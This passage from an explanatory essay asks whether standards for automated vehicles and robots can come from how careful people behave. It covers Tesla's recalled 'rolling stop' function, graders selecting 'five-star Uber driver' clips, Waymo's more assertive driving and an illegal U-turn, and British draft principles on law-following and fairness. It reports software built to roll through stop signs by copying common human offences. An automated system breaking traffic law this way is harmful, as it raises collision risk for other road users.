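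An examiner's standard is easier to apply than "careful", because an institution already trains people to recognise it and can fail those who fall short. But people may drive better in an examination than they do every day, so a tester who wanted records of good driving would have to decide whether to film examiners at work or off duty.

### Cars that copied a common offence

Some developers have instead let cars do what many drivers do, even when this is illegal. Tesla's recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, describes one case. In October 2020, Tesla introduced a "rolling stop" function in a test version of its Full Self-Driving software, which a human driver has to supervise. The function allowed the car to pass a stop sign at an all-way junction without stopping completely.

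The function worked only below 5.6 mph, on roads with limits of 30 mph or less, in good visibility, and when the car detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction. After meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla agreed to remove the function from 53,822 cars through a software update. The company knew of no crashes or injuries, but it acknowledged in its report that failing to stop could increase the risk of a collision.

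Tesla issued another recall in February 2023, covering about 363,000 cars, because the software could behave dangerously at junctions. For example, the cars could enter a junction with a stop sign without fully stopping.

Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that more than 95% of people creep through stop signs. If that figure is right, fewer than 5% stop completely, so an oracle with a 5% threshold would fail a car for obeying the law. Wu and Lin's formula would recommend rolling through with near certainty.

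Isaacson also described how Tesla chose videos to train a later version of the software. Musk told the people grading the clips to look for what a five-star Uber driver would do. Tesla was therefore selecting good drivers too, but passengers may give five stars to a driver who gets them home quickly without fully stopping at stop signs.

There are reasons to let automated cars drive more like people. Some drivers in the Norfolk workshop thought that a car following every rule would frustrate others and might provoke them into dangerous behaviour. In 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Waymo had made its cautious cars more assertive, partly so that they could cope with busy streets. That September, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. The U-turn could have been an ordinary software error, so it does not show that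 the car had learned to break the law from people.

The British draft does not fully settle this conflict. Its first principle requires vehicles to follow traffic law, while its fifth requires them to behave in ways that other road users understand. A car that stops completely at a junction where nearly everybody rolls through may surprise the driver behind. techUK wants regulators to apply the principles flexibly and judge behaviour in context. NHTSA was stricter about the rolling stop, although Tesla had limited it to apparently empty junctions.

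### From safe driving to ethical behaviour

Testers outside road transport could adopt several of these methods. They could decide what makes a person a suitable model before looking at what that person did, and leave out records of people who were drunk or distracted. They could require a machine to do at least as well as the chosen people. They could also check a reference person against recordings of real emergencies, as Olleja and colleagues did with the reference drivers. The British standard also has some of the legitimacy that footage of shoppers lacks, because the government consulted the public and Parliament has to approve the result.

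The content of the standard is harder to transfer. Almost everyone agrees that a crash is bad, and engineers can calculate whether earlier braking would have prevented it. Driving past a stranded motorist causes no crash, and a skilled, sober and attentive driver might do it too. Regulation 157's reference drivers can only brake, so neither could show whether a car ought to stop and help.

The British draft's one explicitly ethical requirement is that automated vehicles should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. Suppose they reduced annual casualties in a city from 100 to 40 among car occupants but raised them from 20 to 30 among cyclists. Total casualties would fall from 120 to 70, yet the vehicles could still violate the requirement. The Department proposed this requirement as a principle of fairness rather than deriving it from records of how people drive,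 and most people who responded to the call for evidence supported it.

For the supermarket robot, a tester would have to find the equivalent of a careful and competent driver. Sober, attentive shoppers who obey the law could still walk past an injured person, especially if they were in a hurry. Trained first-aiders would be a better choice, and they could explain what to do as well as demonstrate it. But a tester who chose them would already have decided that the robot ought to help.
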